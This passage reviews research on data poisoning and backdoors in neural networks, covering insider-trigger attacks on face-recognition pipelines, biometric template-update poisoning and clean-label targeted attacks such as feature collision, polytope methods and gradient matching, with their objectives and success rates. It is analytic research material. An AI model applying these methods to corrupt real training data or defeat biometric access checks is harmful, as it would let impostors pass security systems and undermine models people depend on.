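Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested complete systems of this kind in *SoK*, a paper accepted for a 2026 IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning. A detector first finds the face in the camera image and marks points on it, such as the eyes. An alignment step then rotates and scales the face to put the eyes at fixed positions, here 30% and 70% of the way across the image and a third of the way down. Next, a liveness check classifies what the camera sees as a live person or a spoof, such as a printed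 photograph or a video on a screen. The feature extractor then turns the aligned face, a 112-by-112-pixel image, into an embedding of 512 numbers.

The last step compares this embedding, *a*, with a stored one, *b*. A common measure is the cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The faces match if the similarity reaches a threshold that the developer has set.

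The extractor still learns from labelled photographs. During training, its temporary last layer holds one direction for each person in the training data. Training turns the embedding of each photograph towards the direction of the person named on its label and away from the others. The loss function, which training minimises, also includes a margin, so the embedding has to be closer to the right direction than to any other by a set amount. After training, the developer removes the temporary layer and all the names with it.

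### The two-step attack

The 2017 attack needs a target label, so it can't work in its original form without names. The poison can still affect the embeddings. If many people in the same glasses appear under one name in the training data, the extractor learns to give them similar embeddings, and it keeps doing so after the names are removed.

An attacker can exploit this by having an insider enrol in the system while wearing the trigger. Anybody else who then wears the trigger gets an embedding close to the insider's stored one, so the system lets them in as the insider.

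A simplified calculation shows why both people have to wear it. Suppose that everyone's embedding has length 1 without the trigger, and that the embeddings of different people are at right angles. The trigger adds *t* times another list of length 1, at right angles to all of them. The similarity between two different people who both wear the trigger is then

*t*²/(1 + *t*²).

With *t* = 0 this is 0, and the two don't match. With *t* = 3 it is 0.9, well above a threshold of, say, 0.6. If only one of them wears the trigger, the similarity is 0 however large *t* is. If the insider takes the trigger off, he doesn't match his own stored embedding either, because the similarity is then 1/√(1 + *t*²), or about 0.32. He therefore has to keep wearing it at work, and glasses are easier to explain there than a sticker.

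Unnervik (2024) observed in a doctoral thesis that work on detecting backdoored networks had given little or no consideration to open-set systems. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that attacks designed for closed-set classifiers performed badly on open-set recognition. They got a backdoor to work by changing the loss function. One part of the new loss preserves normal behaviour without the trigger, and the other rewards malicious behaviour with it. The attacker therefore has to control the training process, which is much harder than slipping photographs into the training data.

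Le Roux and colleagues showed that poisoned data alone can backdoor an extractor. They took five extractors with different architectures, already trained on clean data, and trained them further on a set in which 5% of the images were dirty-label poison. The trigger was a small square of random noise in the bottom right corner of the face. On seven standard collections of test faces, all five extractors matched nearly every pair of different people when the square was added. Their performance on ordinary faces stayed about the same.

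The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other. The closed-set attacks that failed on open-set recognition used networks trained on only 5 to 100 people, and those networks also recognised ordinary faces badly. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned a training set of thousands of people, which is closer to how developers build extractors.

The clean-label version of the attack mostly failed with the same small square. It put the square on correctly labelled photographs of a single person, at a stated rate of 30%, presumably of that person's photographs. At most about 14% of the pairs with the square then matched, probably because the extractor can learn to recognise that person by the face without relying much on the square.

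### How much poison the extractor needs

Le Roux and colleagues also tested lower poison rates for the dirty-label attack on one extractor, MobileFaceNet. When they poisoned one training image in 2,000, at least 99.5% of pairs with the square still matched on every test collection. When they poisoned one in 10,000, the backdoor disappeared, and at most 4.2% of pairs matched.

They attribute this sudden collapse to training on the images in batches of 1,024. At a poison rate of 0.0005, about 40% of batches contain at least one poisoned image, but at 0.0001 only about 10% do, so the network may forget what it learned from one poisoned image before the next one arrives. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment varied only the poison rate, not the batch size. If it is right, the poison rate at which the collapse occurs would change with the batch size, and a developer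 couldn't treat 0.0001 as a safe level.

The training set contains millions of photographs, so even a poisoning rate of 0.0005 (0.05%) means thousands of poisoned ones. The two rates are close to the two counts of the poison in the 2017 Berkeley experiment, 0.049% and 0.0095%. If the first count is used, the open-set attack works at about the same rate as the Berkeley attack. If the second is used, the open-set attack fails at about the rate where the Berkeley attack worked.

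### A trigger that matches everybody

The two-step attack needs an insider willing to enrol with the trigger. A trigger that made its wearer match anyone already enrolled would be far more dangerous. Le Roux and colleagues tried to create such backdoors by mixing up the labels of images with the trigger and by changing the loss function. These attacks succeeded at most 15.2% of the time on the extractor alone, and the highest rates came from the models that had learned their ordinary task worst.

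One reason for the failure is geometric. If the embeddings of the enrolled people are at right angles to one another, an embedding that is equally similar to *n* of them can have a similarity of at most 1/√*n* to each. This limit is 0.71 for two people, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for 100. With a threshold of 0.6, no embedding could match more than two people. Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles, so an attacker may be able to exceed these limits, but a good extractor spreads people's embeddings out, which makes a universal match difficult.

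### Surviving the whole pipeline

An attack that works on an extractor may fail in a complete system, because the other models can distort or reject the triggered image first. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors into 20 pipelines and tested 15 attack scenarios, each with at most one poisoned model. Half of the test images were live photographs and half were spoofs, and together they covered 256 people.

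For each attack they calculated a survival rate,

*S* = *D* × *L* × *E*.

Here *D* is a score for how reliably the detector finds faces with the trigger, and *L* is the share of detected faces that the liveness check accepts. *E* is the share of pairs of accepted faces that match, where each pair shows two different people with the same trigger.

One scenario brought back the Berkeley glasses, resized to fit over the eyes. The researchers poisoned only the liveness check. They pasted the glasses onto spoofs and changed the label from "spoof" to "live", with poisoned examples making up 10% of the check's training set. Tested alone, the poisoned check accepted every spoof with the glasses. In the pipeline that the paper uses as its main example, the survival rate was

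0.970 × 0.866 × 0.625 = 0.525,

or 52.5%. Over all 20 pipelines it ranged from 15.0% to 68.0%.

The last factor in this calculation comes from an extractor that nobody had poisoned. It matched 62.5% of pairs of different people because both had the same glasses pasted over their eyes. The next table gives the share of such pairs that each extractor matched, in pipelines with the same detector and the same type of liveness check.

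| Extractor | Small square, extractor not poisoned | Glasses, extractor not poisoned | Small square, extractor poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 4.6% | 47.1% | 97.5% |
| IRSE50 | 0.5% | 23.8% | 95.6% |
| MobileFaceNet | 2.9% | 62.5% | 97.8% |
| ResNet50 | 1.3% | 30.8% | 97.2% |
| RobFaceNet | 11.5% | 80.0% | 97.9% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the ones for unpoisoned extractors come from spoofs, while the last comes from live faces with a somewhat larger square. Even so, the small square causes almost no false matches unless the extractor is poisoned, so its high match rates are good evidence that the poisoning worked. The glasses cause many false matches even when the extractor is unpoisoned, probably because they cover the eyes with identical pixels.

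The matching thresholds also seem to have been loose. A door-entry system that matched 2.9% of pairs of strangers would be too insecure to use. A stricter threshold would also reduce the matches caused by the glasses, but the results don't show by how much.

It is also unclear how much the poison in the liveness check contributed. No run tested faces with the glasses against an unpoisoned check, so some of the spoofs might have passed anyway. The 52.5% success rate therefore measures the combined attack, and part of it would probably remain if the attacker had poisoned nothing.

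A faint wave pattern across the whole face had an even higher survival rate, 82.5% in the example pipeline with a poisoned liveness check, but it had the same problem. The unpoisoned extractor already matched 89.6% of the pairs with the pattern, and poisoning the extractor instead of the liveness check raised that share only to 95.3%.

### When the other models get in the way

The small square shows how much a complete system can weaken an attack. It matched practically every pair when Le Roux and colleagues tested the poisoned extractor alone, but in the example pipeline the survival rate was

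0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 0.198,

or 19.8%. The detector found nearly all the faces, and the extractor matched nearly all the pairs it received. But the unpoisoned liveness check rejected about four in five of the faces, although they came from photographs of live people. Software had pasted the square onto them, and the check may have treated it as a sign of tampering. A real object might get through more easily.

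The formula also includes the detector and the liveness check only once, which is correct for an attacker who arrives after the insider has enrolled. If the insider's own photograph must also pass both checks at the first attempt, the rate for the square falls to about 4%, and the rate for the glasses falls from 52.5% to about 44%. The rates would fall less if the insider could try repeatedly.

With an image-quality check before the liveness check, the square's survival rate was 51.3%, compared with 19.8% without the quality check. An additional filter can only remove faces, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. The quality check let through 90.3% of the faces with the square, which suggests that it wouldn't stop this attack by itself.

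Poisoning the detector gave the highest survival rate in the example pipeline. The researchers added the wave pattern to faces in the detector's training data and rotated the marked points by 30 degrees. The poisoned detector then marked the wrong points on any face with the pattern, so the alignment step turned the face the wrong way. The liveness check accepted 97.6% of these crooked faces, the extractor matched 98.3% of the pairs, and the survival rate was 93.4%. Replacing only the liveness check with the other one cut the survival rate to 0.9%, because that check rejected almost all of the crooked faces.

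In another detector attack, the poisoned model detected a printed pattern as a face. With the pattern on white paper in front of a real camera, more than 95% of attempts passed through the full pipeline. The extractor was then comparing two pictures of the same pattern, so the match is unsurprising.

### The sticky-note trial

The most realistic test of a poisoned extractor used a beige sticky note. Le Roux and colleagues photographed the note 20 times from different angles, pasted the photos onto faces in the training data, and trained MobileFaceNet on the result. The attack always worked on edited test images.

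The researchers then built a complete system around the extractor, with an unpoisoned detector and liveness check, and photographed ten people holding the real note in nine sessions over two days. The survival rate was about 70% when both photographs in a pair came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days. The researchers attributed the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

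The lower figure matters more for the two-step attack, because the insider will normally enrol well before anyone else uses the trigger. An attacker who can try several times might do better than one in five, but if one attempt fails, others made in the same light with the same stored photograph will tend to fail too. The note also stopped working when a hand covered two or more of its sides, when somebody drew a large circle on it, or when squeezing it made its surface unevenly bright. Glasses sit in a more predictable place, so they might vary less between days, but the trial didn't include them.

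### Poisoning the stored faces instead

An attacker may not need to alter the training data if an insider can enrol while wearing an unusual object. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, designed an attack called FIBA that works on unpoisoned feature extractors. They optimised a pattern, worn over part of the face, so that different wearers get similar embeddings. An insider enrols wearing the pattern, and others then wear it to pass as the insider.

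The pattern is an adversarial example, like Sharif's glasses, but the attacker uses it during enrolment as well as recognition. This makes it easier to share. An earlier enrolment attack had to be designed around the faces of the people who would use it, and its success rate fell almost to zero with ten users. FIBA doesn't require photographs of later users. Chen, Shen and colleagues tested it on six recognition models, five commercial services and three devices, and reported success rates of up to 100% in some settings.

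Le Roux and colleagues rebuilt the attack with a pattern designed using other extractors. In their example pipeline, 97.1% of pairs of different people with the pattern matched, but the liveness check accepted only 24.9% of the faces. The survival rate was therefore 23.6%, slightly higher than the 19.8% for the small square with a poisoned extractor. The main advantage of poisoning the extractor is that the trigger can be smaller and less conspicuous.

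Some attacks don't need an insider. Many systems store new images of a user from time to time to keep up with changes such as a beard or ageing. Apple's Face ID, for example, can add an image after a successful login. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic showed in *Biometric Backdoors* how an attacker could use these updates to add his own face to somebody else's account.

Suppose a system accepts any face whose embedding is within a distance of 1 of a stored one, and then stores the new embedding too. The attacker's embedding is 2.5 from the user's. He first wears a disguise that puts his embedding on the line between the two, 0.9 from the user's, and the system accepts and stores it. With a weaker disguise, he adds another embedding on the same line, 1.8 from the user's. His undisguised face is now only 0.7 from a stored embedding, so the system accepts it from then on. The user can still log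 in, and so has little reason to suspect anything.

The attacker in the Oxford study had a photograph of the user but didn't know the stored embeddings. When he knew the extractor and the rules for updates, the attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten added images. The success rate was about 15% when he had to design his disguises on a different extractor.

Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a defence based on the direction of the updates. A series of malicious images moves steadily from the user's face towards the attacker's, whereas ordinary changes are usually less consistent. Their detector caught more than 99% of attacks after two added images. It sometimes raises false alarms, because a genuine change in the user's appearance can also move the embeddings steadily in one direction. When they set the detector so that the rates of missed attacks and false alarms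 were equal, each was between 7% and 14%, depending on what had changed in the user's appearance.

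## Experiments on single inputs that carry no trigger

An attacker can use a trigger only if they can put it into the input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. She can't edit the competitor's message, but she can send her own messages to people whose mail the filter learns from.

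The filter has to misclassify the competitor's unaltered email. An attacker who controls the labels can achieve this with a method similar to the one-photograph attack from 2017. Most of the experiments below instead use clean-label poison, where the attacker makes only slight changes to correctly labelled pictures. He could put these pictures online and wait for a data collector to download them.

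### A problem inside a problem

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) imagine a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants it to classify one particular bag as safe and can slightly alter a small part of the training set.

Let *t* be the picture of his bag and *y*\* the target label, "safe". The training set has *N* pictures *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, and the attacker adds a change *Δ*ᵢ to some of them. The loss *L*(*x*, *y*; *θ*) measures how far a network with weights *θ* is from giving picture *x* the label *y*. The attacker looks for the changes *Δ* that minimise

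*L*(*t*, *y*\*; *θ*(*Δ*)),

where *θ*(*Δ*) stands for the weights that minimise

(1/*N*) × Σᵢ *L*(*x*ᵢ + *Δ*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ; *θ*).

The developer solves the second problem by training the network. The attacker must solve the first, but he can influence the weights only by altering the training pictures. He may change each colour value by at most *ε*, so that the pictures still match their labels.

To improve his poisoned pictures, the attacker needs to know how a small change in one pixel would alter the trained weights, and how those weights would then classify his bag. Researchers can calculate this for logistic regression. But a deep network is trained in thousands of steps, each dependent on the one before, so an exact calculation would have to trace the pixel's effect through all of them. The attacker also doesn't know the random weights the developer will start from.

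MetaPoison, a method from 2020, traced the poison's effect through only two training steps at a time. Geiping and colleagues estimated that one attack still took as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. The other methods replace the nested problem with a simpler one.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues calculated their poisoned examples without modeling the training process. Their method, feature collision, is suited to attacking a developer who takes an existing feature extractor, leaves it unchanged and trains only a new last layer on its embeddings. Developers often do this when they have few examples of their own.

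The attacker starts with a base picture *b* that really does belong under the target label. If *f*(*x*) is the embedding of picture *x*, he looks for the picture that minimises

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)|² + *β* × |*x* − *b*|².

The first term moves the picture's embedding towards the target's. The second keeps the picture looking like the base, and *β* sets the balance between them. The result might look like a dog to a person but have almost the same embedding as a particular fish. When the developer trains the last layer to label this embedding "dog", the fish usually gets the same label because its embedding is so close.

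A barely visible change to a picture can greatly change the extractor's output, as a simplified feature shows. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 colour values. Suppose the feature adds half of these values and subtracts the other half. Raising each added value by 2 and lowering each subtracted value by 2 is practically invisible, but it raises the feature by 6,144. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 raises the feature by at most 255.

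The researchers tested the method on a classifier for dogs and fish with 1,801 training pictures, one of them poisoned. All 1,099 attacks, each with a different target, succeeded. Clean accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

The conditions were ideal for the attacker, who knew the exact feature extractor. The last layer also had more weights (2,048) than there were training examples, so it could fit every example perfectly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

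Retraining the whole network made the attack much harder. These experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as frogs, ships and planes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A single poisoned frog image no longer worked, because the early layers adapted until its embedding was back among those of the other frogs, while the target, a plane, stayed among the planes.

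The researchers then made 50 poisoned pictures from different base pictures and blended the target into each one at up to 30% strength. The network could not easily separate so many different pictures from the target, and training often moved the target's embedding along with theirs. The attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. It made the network classify a plane as a frog in 53% of attempts with random targets, and in 70% with the planes that the clean network had classified with the least confidence. The network still started from trained weights, which made the attack easier than it would have been against a network trained from scratch.

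### Surrounding the target

Feature collision relies on a particular extractor. Two pictures with nearly the same embedding in the attacker's extractor may have quite different ones in the developer's. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) therefore surrounded the target's embedding with those of the poisoned pictures instead of trying to make each one match it.

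Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the target's is (0, 0). A poisoned picture at (0.5, 0) is close to the target, but a boundary that crosses the line between them at (0.25, 0) still separates the two. Now suppose there are two poisoned pictures of ships, at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Each is six times as far from the target, but any straight boundary that puts both on the ship side also puts every point between them on that side, including the target.

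The same holds for longer embeddings. A linear classifier computes a score *w* · *z* + *c* for an embedding *z*. If the target's embedding is a weighted average of the poisoned ones, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so a classifier that labels all the poisoned pictures as ships also labels the target as a ship. Zhu and colleagues also proved that if the target's embedding is not such an average, some linear classifier will label all the poisoned pictures as ships and the target as something else.

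The set of all weighted averages is called a convex polytope, which gives the attack its name. Since the attacker doesn't know the developer's extractor, he trains several substitutes *φ*ᵢ and tries to surround the target in all of them. He chooses the poisoned pictures *p*ⱼ and the weights *c*ᵢⱼ to minimise

Σᵢ |*φ*ᵢ(*t*) − Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *φ*ᵢ(*p*ⱼ)|² / |*φ*ᵢ(*t*)|².

The weights can't be negative, and for each extractor they must add up to 1.

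In the main test, the attacker used 18 substitute networks and could change each colour value in a poisoned picture by up to about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker added five poisoned ships to a set of 500 pictures on which the developer trained the last layer, a poison rate of 1%. The attack made frogs pass as ships about half the time or more on most of the eight networks tested. Two of the eight had architectures that the attacker had not used. Feature collision with the same substitutes never succeeded more than 50% of the time.

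When the developer retrained every layer, the attack almost always failed. A version that surrounded the target in several layers at once succeeded more than 60% of the time if the attacker had a substitute model with the same architecture as the developer's.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a weakness in this method. The search has no reason to continue once the target is just inside the polytope, and in a slightly different extractor the target may then fall outside it. They fixed all the weights at 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of poisoned pictures, so the attacker minimises

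Σᵢ |*φ*ᵢ(*t*) − (1/*k*) × Σⱼ *φ*ᵢ(*p*ⱼ)|² / |*φ*ᵢ(*t*)|².

The target now has to be near the centre of the polytope. This change also removes the search for weights, which was the slowest part of the calculation. Making five poisoned pictures took 47 minutes on average instead of 1,002. With a further refinement, the success rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the convex polytope attack's when the developer trained only the last layer, and about 27 points higher when the developer retrained the whole model.

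In a shorter run, the success rate rose with the number of poisoned pictures, from 28% with three to 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. With five pictures and changes to each colour value limited to about 2.5 instead of 25, the rate was only 4.5%, so the attack depended heavily on changes that a careful checker might see.

These results also depended on what the attacker knew about the data. In the main tests, he trained his substitutes on the same pictures that the developer used to train the extractor. When he used entirely different pictures from the same collection, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time.

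Aghakhani and colleagues also tried to attack an object instead of a single picture of it. They used photographs of cars taken from all sides and matched the poisoned pictures to the average embedding of five views. The attack worked on 49.56% of the views that the attacker had not used, over 16 percentage points more than with one view. It still needed only five poisoned pictures. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a real situation in which a camera records a person or a bag.

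### Gradient matching

Feature-collision and convex-polytope attacks both need a feature extractor that changes little during training. If a developer trains a network from random weights, no such extractor exists when the attacker makes the poison. Geiping and colleagues developed gradient matching for this case.

The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way to reduce the loss. A copy of the target with the wrong label would gradually train the network to give that wrong answer. The attacker can't add one to the training data, but he can alter correctly labelled pictures so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled target's would.

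Call the target's gradient for the wrong label *g*, and the sum of the poisoned pictures' gradients for their correct labels *h*. The attacker minimises

1 − (*g* · *h*) / (|*g*| |*h*|),

which is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 if the two point in the same direction.

A training step of size *α* on the poisoned pictures changes the weights by −*α* × *h*. The loss for the wrong answer then changes by about −*α* × (*g* · *h*). With *g* = (3, 4), *h* = (4, 3) and *α* = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.24, almost as much as the 0.25 it would fall from training directly on the mislabelled target.

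The attacker can match the gradients for only one set of weights, usually those of a clean, already trained network, but the developer's network passes through many others during training. Geiping and colleagues proved that the loss for the wrong answer keeps falling if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, but nothing guarantees that the gradients will stay aligned. In their measurements, the target's gradient and the gradient of the training data pointed, on average, in similar directions throughout training on the poisoned data, while in training on clean data they soon pointed in opposing directions.

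The attacker has to know the network's architecture and have the pictures he wants to alter, but he doesn't need the rest of the training data. He picks pictures from the class of the target label, adds random changes within the limit and improves these changes in 250 steps. He does this from eight random starts and keeps the best result.

At each step, the attacker also shifts, crops or mirrors the pictures at random, because developers commonly do the same during training. When the developer did this, the attack's success rate rose from 32.5% to 91.25% if the attacker did it too.

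In a comparison on CIFAR-10, researchers altered 500 pictures (1% of the training set), changing each colour value by at most 16. With gradient matching, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misclassified the target as intended 90% of the time. With MetaPoison, the rate was 42.5%. Replacing the gradient-matching formula with those of the bullseye polytope and feature collision gave rates of 3.75% and 1.25%, respectively.

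The method also worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack succeeded 80% of the time when it poisoned 0.05% of the training set and changed each colour value by at most 8. The calculation took under four hours on a graphics processor, whereas MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

To poison 0.05% of ImageNet, the attacker had to alter about half of the pictures in one class, because all the poisoned pictures come from that class and the average class makes up only 0.1% of the collection. On CIFAR-10, a poison rate of 1% is 10% of a class.

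The researchers also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its architecture. In five runs with one target, the target label was always among the model's five most likely answers, but it came first only once.

### Attacks on a group of similar inputs

Subpopulation poisoning lies between a single-input attack and a trigger that works for anyone. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tried to make a model misclassify one group of inputs, including members the attacker had never seen, without changing its predictions on other inputs.

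A rule *F* assigns the value 1 to inputs in the group and 0 to all others. The attack's success then depends on two numbers:

target damage = error rate after poisoning − error rate before, for inputs with *F*(*x*) = 1

collateral damage = error rate after poisoning − error rate before, for inputs with *F*(*x*) = 0

The attacker wants the first to be large and the second close to zero. The attack is called a single-input attack if the group contains only one input, and availability poisoning if it contains all inputs.

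The attacker can define the group by known features, such as age and race in a dataset of faces, or by clustering embeddings. A cluster that stands apart from the other data is a better target, because the model can learn a wrong answer for it without changing its answers for many other inputs. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker takes members of the group from a similar dataset of his own and adds them to the training data with a wrong label. This is dirty-label poison, so someone inspecting the data could notice it more easily than the images made by gradient matching.

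A CIFAR-10 model trained with 126 poisoned pictures, about 0.5% of the training set, misclassified 74% of one group. Another experiment used a set of 7,000 faces, and the task was to tell men from women. There, 29 poisoned examples raised the error for one group by 50%.

Both figures come from especially vulnerable groups. In another test on faces, the researchers added twice as many poisoned examples as the targeted group had members. The error rate rose by 40 percentage points in the worst-affected group, but by an average of only 14.4 points in the ten worst. An attacker who cares about one particular group may therefore do much less damage than one who can choose the most vulnerable group.

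### The same attacks under equal conditions

By 2020, researchers had published success rates measured on different networks and datasets, with different limits on how much a picture could change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced several attacks under roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. The table shows the results for the two single-input attacks.

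| Condition changed | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Standard training, with random crops and mirroring | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the developer's network | 4% | 88% (already the original network) |
| Colour values change by at most 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
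| Mirror image of the target | 7% | 40% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 19% instead of 12% for the convex polytope attack under standard training, but either figure represents a steep fall. Some of the supposedly clean-label pictures were also easy to spot, including one of a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable.

The mirror-image test matters most for attacks on physical objects. An attacker who expects a camera to photograph him or his bag can't know the exact picture in advance, and a method that fails on a mirrored copy of its target picture will probably fail on the camera's picture too. But mirroring changes a picture more than a slightly different camera angle does, so the test may be too severe.

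Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the poison rate alone is a poor basis for comparison. At a rate of 1%, the convex polytope attack always succeeded with five poisoned pictures among 500, but succeeded 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Feature collision became more successful with the same increase in dataset size.

A common test allowed each colour value to change by at most 8. The attacker always had their own network, and the developer used the same one, a different one or one trained from scratch. TinyImageNet, the second dataset, has 200 classes with 500 training pictures each.

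| Test | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same extractor | 22% | 33% | 85% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, different extractor | 7% | 7% | 8.5% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 26% |
| TinyImageNet, same extractor | 49% | 14% | 100% | not tested |
| TinyImageNet, different extractor | 2% | 1% | 10.5% | not tested |
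| TinyImageNet, from scratch | 4% | 0% | 44% | 32% |

No attack did well in every setting. The bullseye polytope was extremely effective against a known extractor and nearly useless against an unknown one. Its lead over gradient matching in the last row means little, because the test had only 25 trials and the difference was 11 successes to 8.

Aghakhani and colleagues reasonably pointed out that they had designed the bullseye polytope attack for existing feature extractors, not for training from scratch. Their test with several views of a car also partly answers the objection about mirrored pictures.

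Geiping and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 test themselves, and gradient matching had an average success rate of about 30%. The rate ranged from 45% on ResNet-18, the architecture they had used to make the poison, to 8% on VGG11. When they made the poison with two networks of each of the three architectures tested, the rate on VGG11 rose to 35% and the average to about 41%. One set of poisoned pictures can therefore work on several architectures, but the attacker had to include those architectures when making the poison.

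Using several networks also helped older attacks. In a test by Schwarzschild and colleagues with 250 poisoned pictures, using several networks raised feature collision's success rate against feature extractors unknown to the attacker from 17% to 69%. But the poisoned pictures made up a tenth of the training set. If they all came from one class, as is usual, they made up that entire class.

An outsider would struggle to control so much of a class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and looked at the first 100 results. The most common source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 of them.

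### Easy and hard targets

Even under fixed conditions, it is hard to tell from an attack's average success rate whether it will work on a particular input. Feature collision, the bullseye polytope and gradient matching are still common test cases, for example in *SAGE*, the work by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) on cleaning training data. Researchers usually report average success over random targets, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that this is misleading.

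In one experiment, researchers used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures of planes, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for each picture. They ran each of these 900 attacks eight times, with different random starting weights. The poison rate was 1% of the training set, and the attacker knew the training data, the architecture and the training procedure. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17.44% succeeded in three or fewer.

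This spread is wider than chance would produce, so some pictures and labels are much easier to attack than others. If every attack had the same 78.94% chance of success in each trial, about 15% of them would succeed in all eight trials, and only about 1% would succeed in three or fewer.

Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test attacks on the hardest targets, because an attack that works only on easy ones doesn't show the real threat. This makes sense for measuring how powerful an attack method is, but for a developer the worst case is the easiest target. The loan applicant from the first section has only one application, and his chances depend on how vulnerable it is. A malware author who can write 50 versions of a program needs only one that the model is likely to misclassify. The average success rate over random targets is therefore the wrong estimate of either attacker's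 chances.

### Predicting which inputs are vulnerable

Xu and colleagues looked for ways to tell easy targets from hard ones without running an attack. Their first measure, ergodic prediction accuracy or EPA, is based on how consistently a clean model gets an input right while it is still learning. They train the model *M* times from different starting weights, for *N* epochs each, and check its answer after every epoch:

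EPA = (number of correct answers) / (*M* × *N*).

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 training runs of 40 epochs each, giving 4,000 predictions per image. Attacks on a car image with an EPA of 0.9988 succeeded 22.22% of the time, compared with 90.28% for a car image with an EPA of 0.6775 and 98.61% for one with an EPA of 0.0275.

The last car shows a problem with such comparisons. A clean model almost never recognises it as a car, so for some target labels the poisoning may have changed the result little or not at all. Xu and colleagues ran 72,000 trials on the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For planes, the attack succeeded in 47.28% of trials on the high-EPA pictures and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones, but some of that gap could come from pictures that the clean model already got wrong.

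Two other tests avoid this problem. In the first, a developer trained only the last layer, and the researchers chose targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the high-EPA targets and 28.4% of the low-EPA ones, while the bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%. In the second, the researchers used gradient matching to make the model misclassify planes as birds, choosing only planes that the clean model recognised with great confidence after training. The attack succeeded on 46.8% of the planes in the group with an average EPA of 0.9955 and 90.5% in the group with an average of 0.9249. The model's final confidence was slightly higher for the second group, so it did not indicate that those planes were easier to attack.

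Poisoning more of the training set helped only a little when the target was hard to attack. For ten pictures with high EPA, which are the hard targets, the attack succeeded 63.8% of the time when 1% of the training set was poisoned and 72.5% of the time at 5%. For ten pictures with low EPA, it already succeeded 70% of the time at 0.1%, or 50 poisoned pictures.

EPA requires the correct label, which a developer may not have for new inputs. A variant called the dominant prediction score uses the share of answers that went to the most common label, whether or not it was correct. Among the fifth of CIFAR-10 test pictures with the highest scores, the most common label was correct 99.55% of the time.

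Neither score takes the target label into account, although a plane may be easier to pass off as a bird than as a frog. For this, Xu and colleagues measured how far a clean model's weights have to move before it gives the wrong answer. If *w* stands for the clean weights and *g* for the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, the poisoning distance *δ* is the smallest step *η* for which a model with the weights

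*w* − *η* × *g*

gives the target the wrong label. A computer can find it by trying larger and smaller steps, and all nine distances for one picture take 1.3 seconds.

In a linear model with two labels, the distance has a simple formula. If *s* is the score for the correct label and *x* the input, then

*δ* = *s* / (*σ*(*s*) × |*x*|²), where *σ*(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^−*s*).

With |*x*|² = 20, a confident score of 4 gives a distance of about 0.20 and a score of 1 gives about 0.07, so the second input would need a step about a third as large.

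The last measure, *τ*, comes from an earlier theorem. It is the poison rate below which training can't settle at the weights reached by this step. Other weights that also misclassify the target might need less poison.

For each of the ten classes, the researchers compared the hardest target label to achieve with the easiest. The average distance was larger for the harder label in eight classes, as expected, but smaller for cats and horses. The minimum poison rate also ranked eight of the ten pairs correctly. Both measures varied far more between individual pictures than between the averages for the two labels, so neither can reliably predict how difficult a single attack will be.

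EPA has similar limits. It separates the extremes well, but among 200 random pictures from one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none). For the bullseye polytope attack, the correlation was −0.511.

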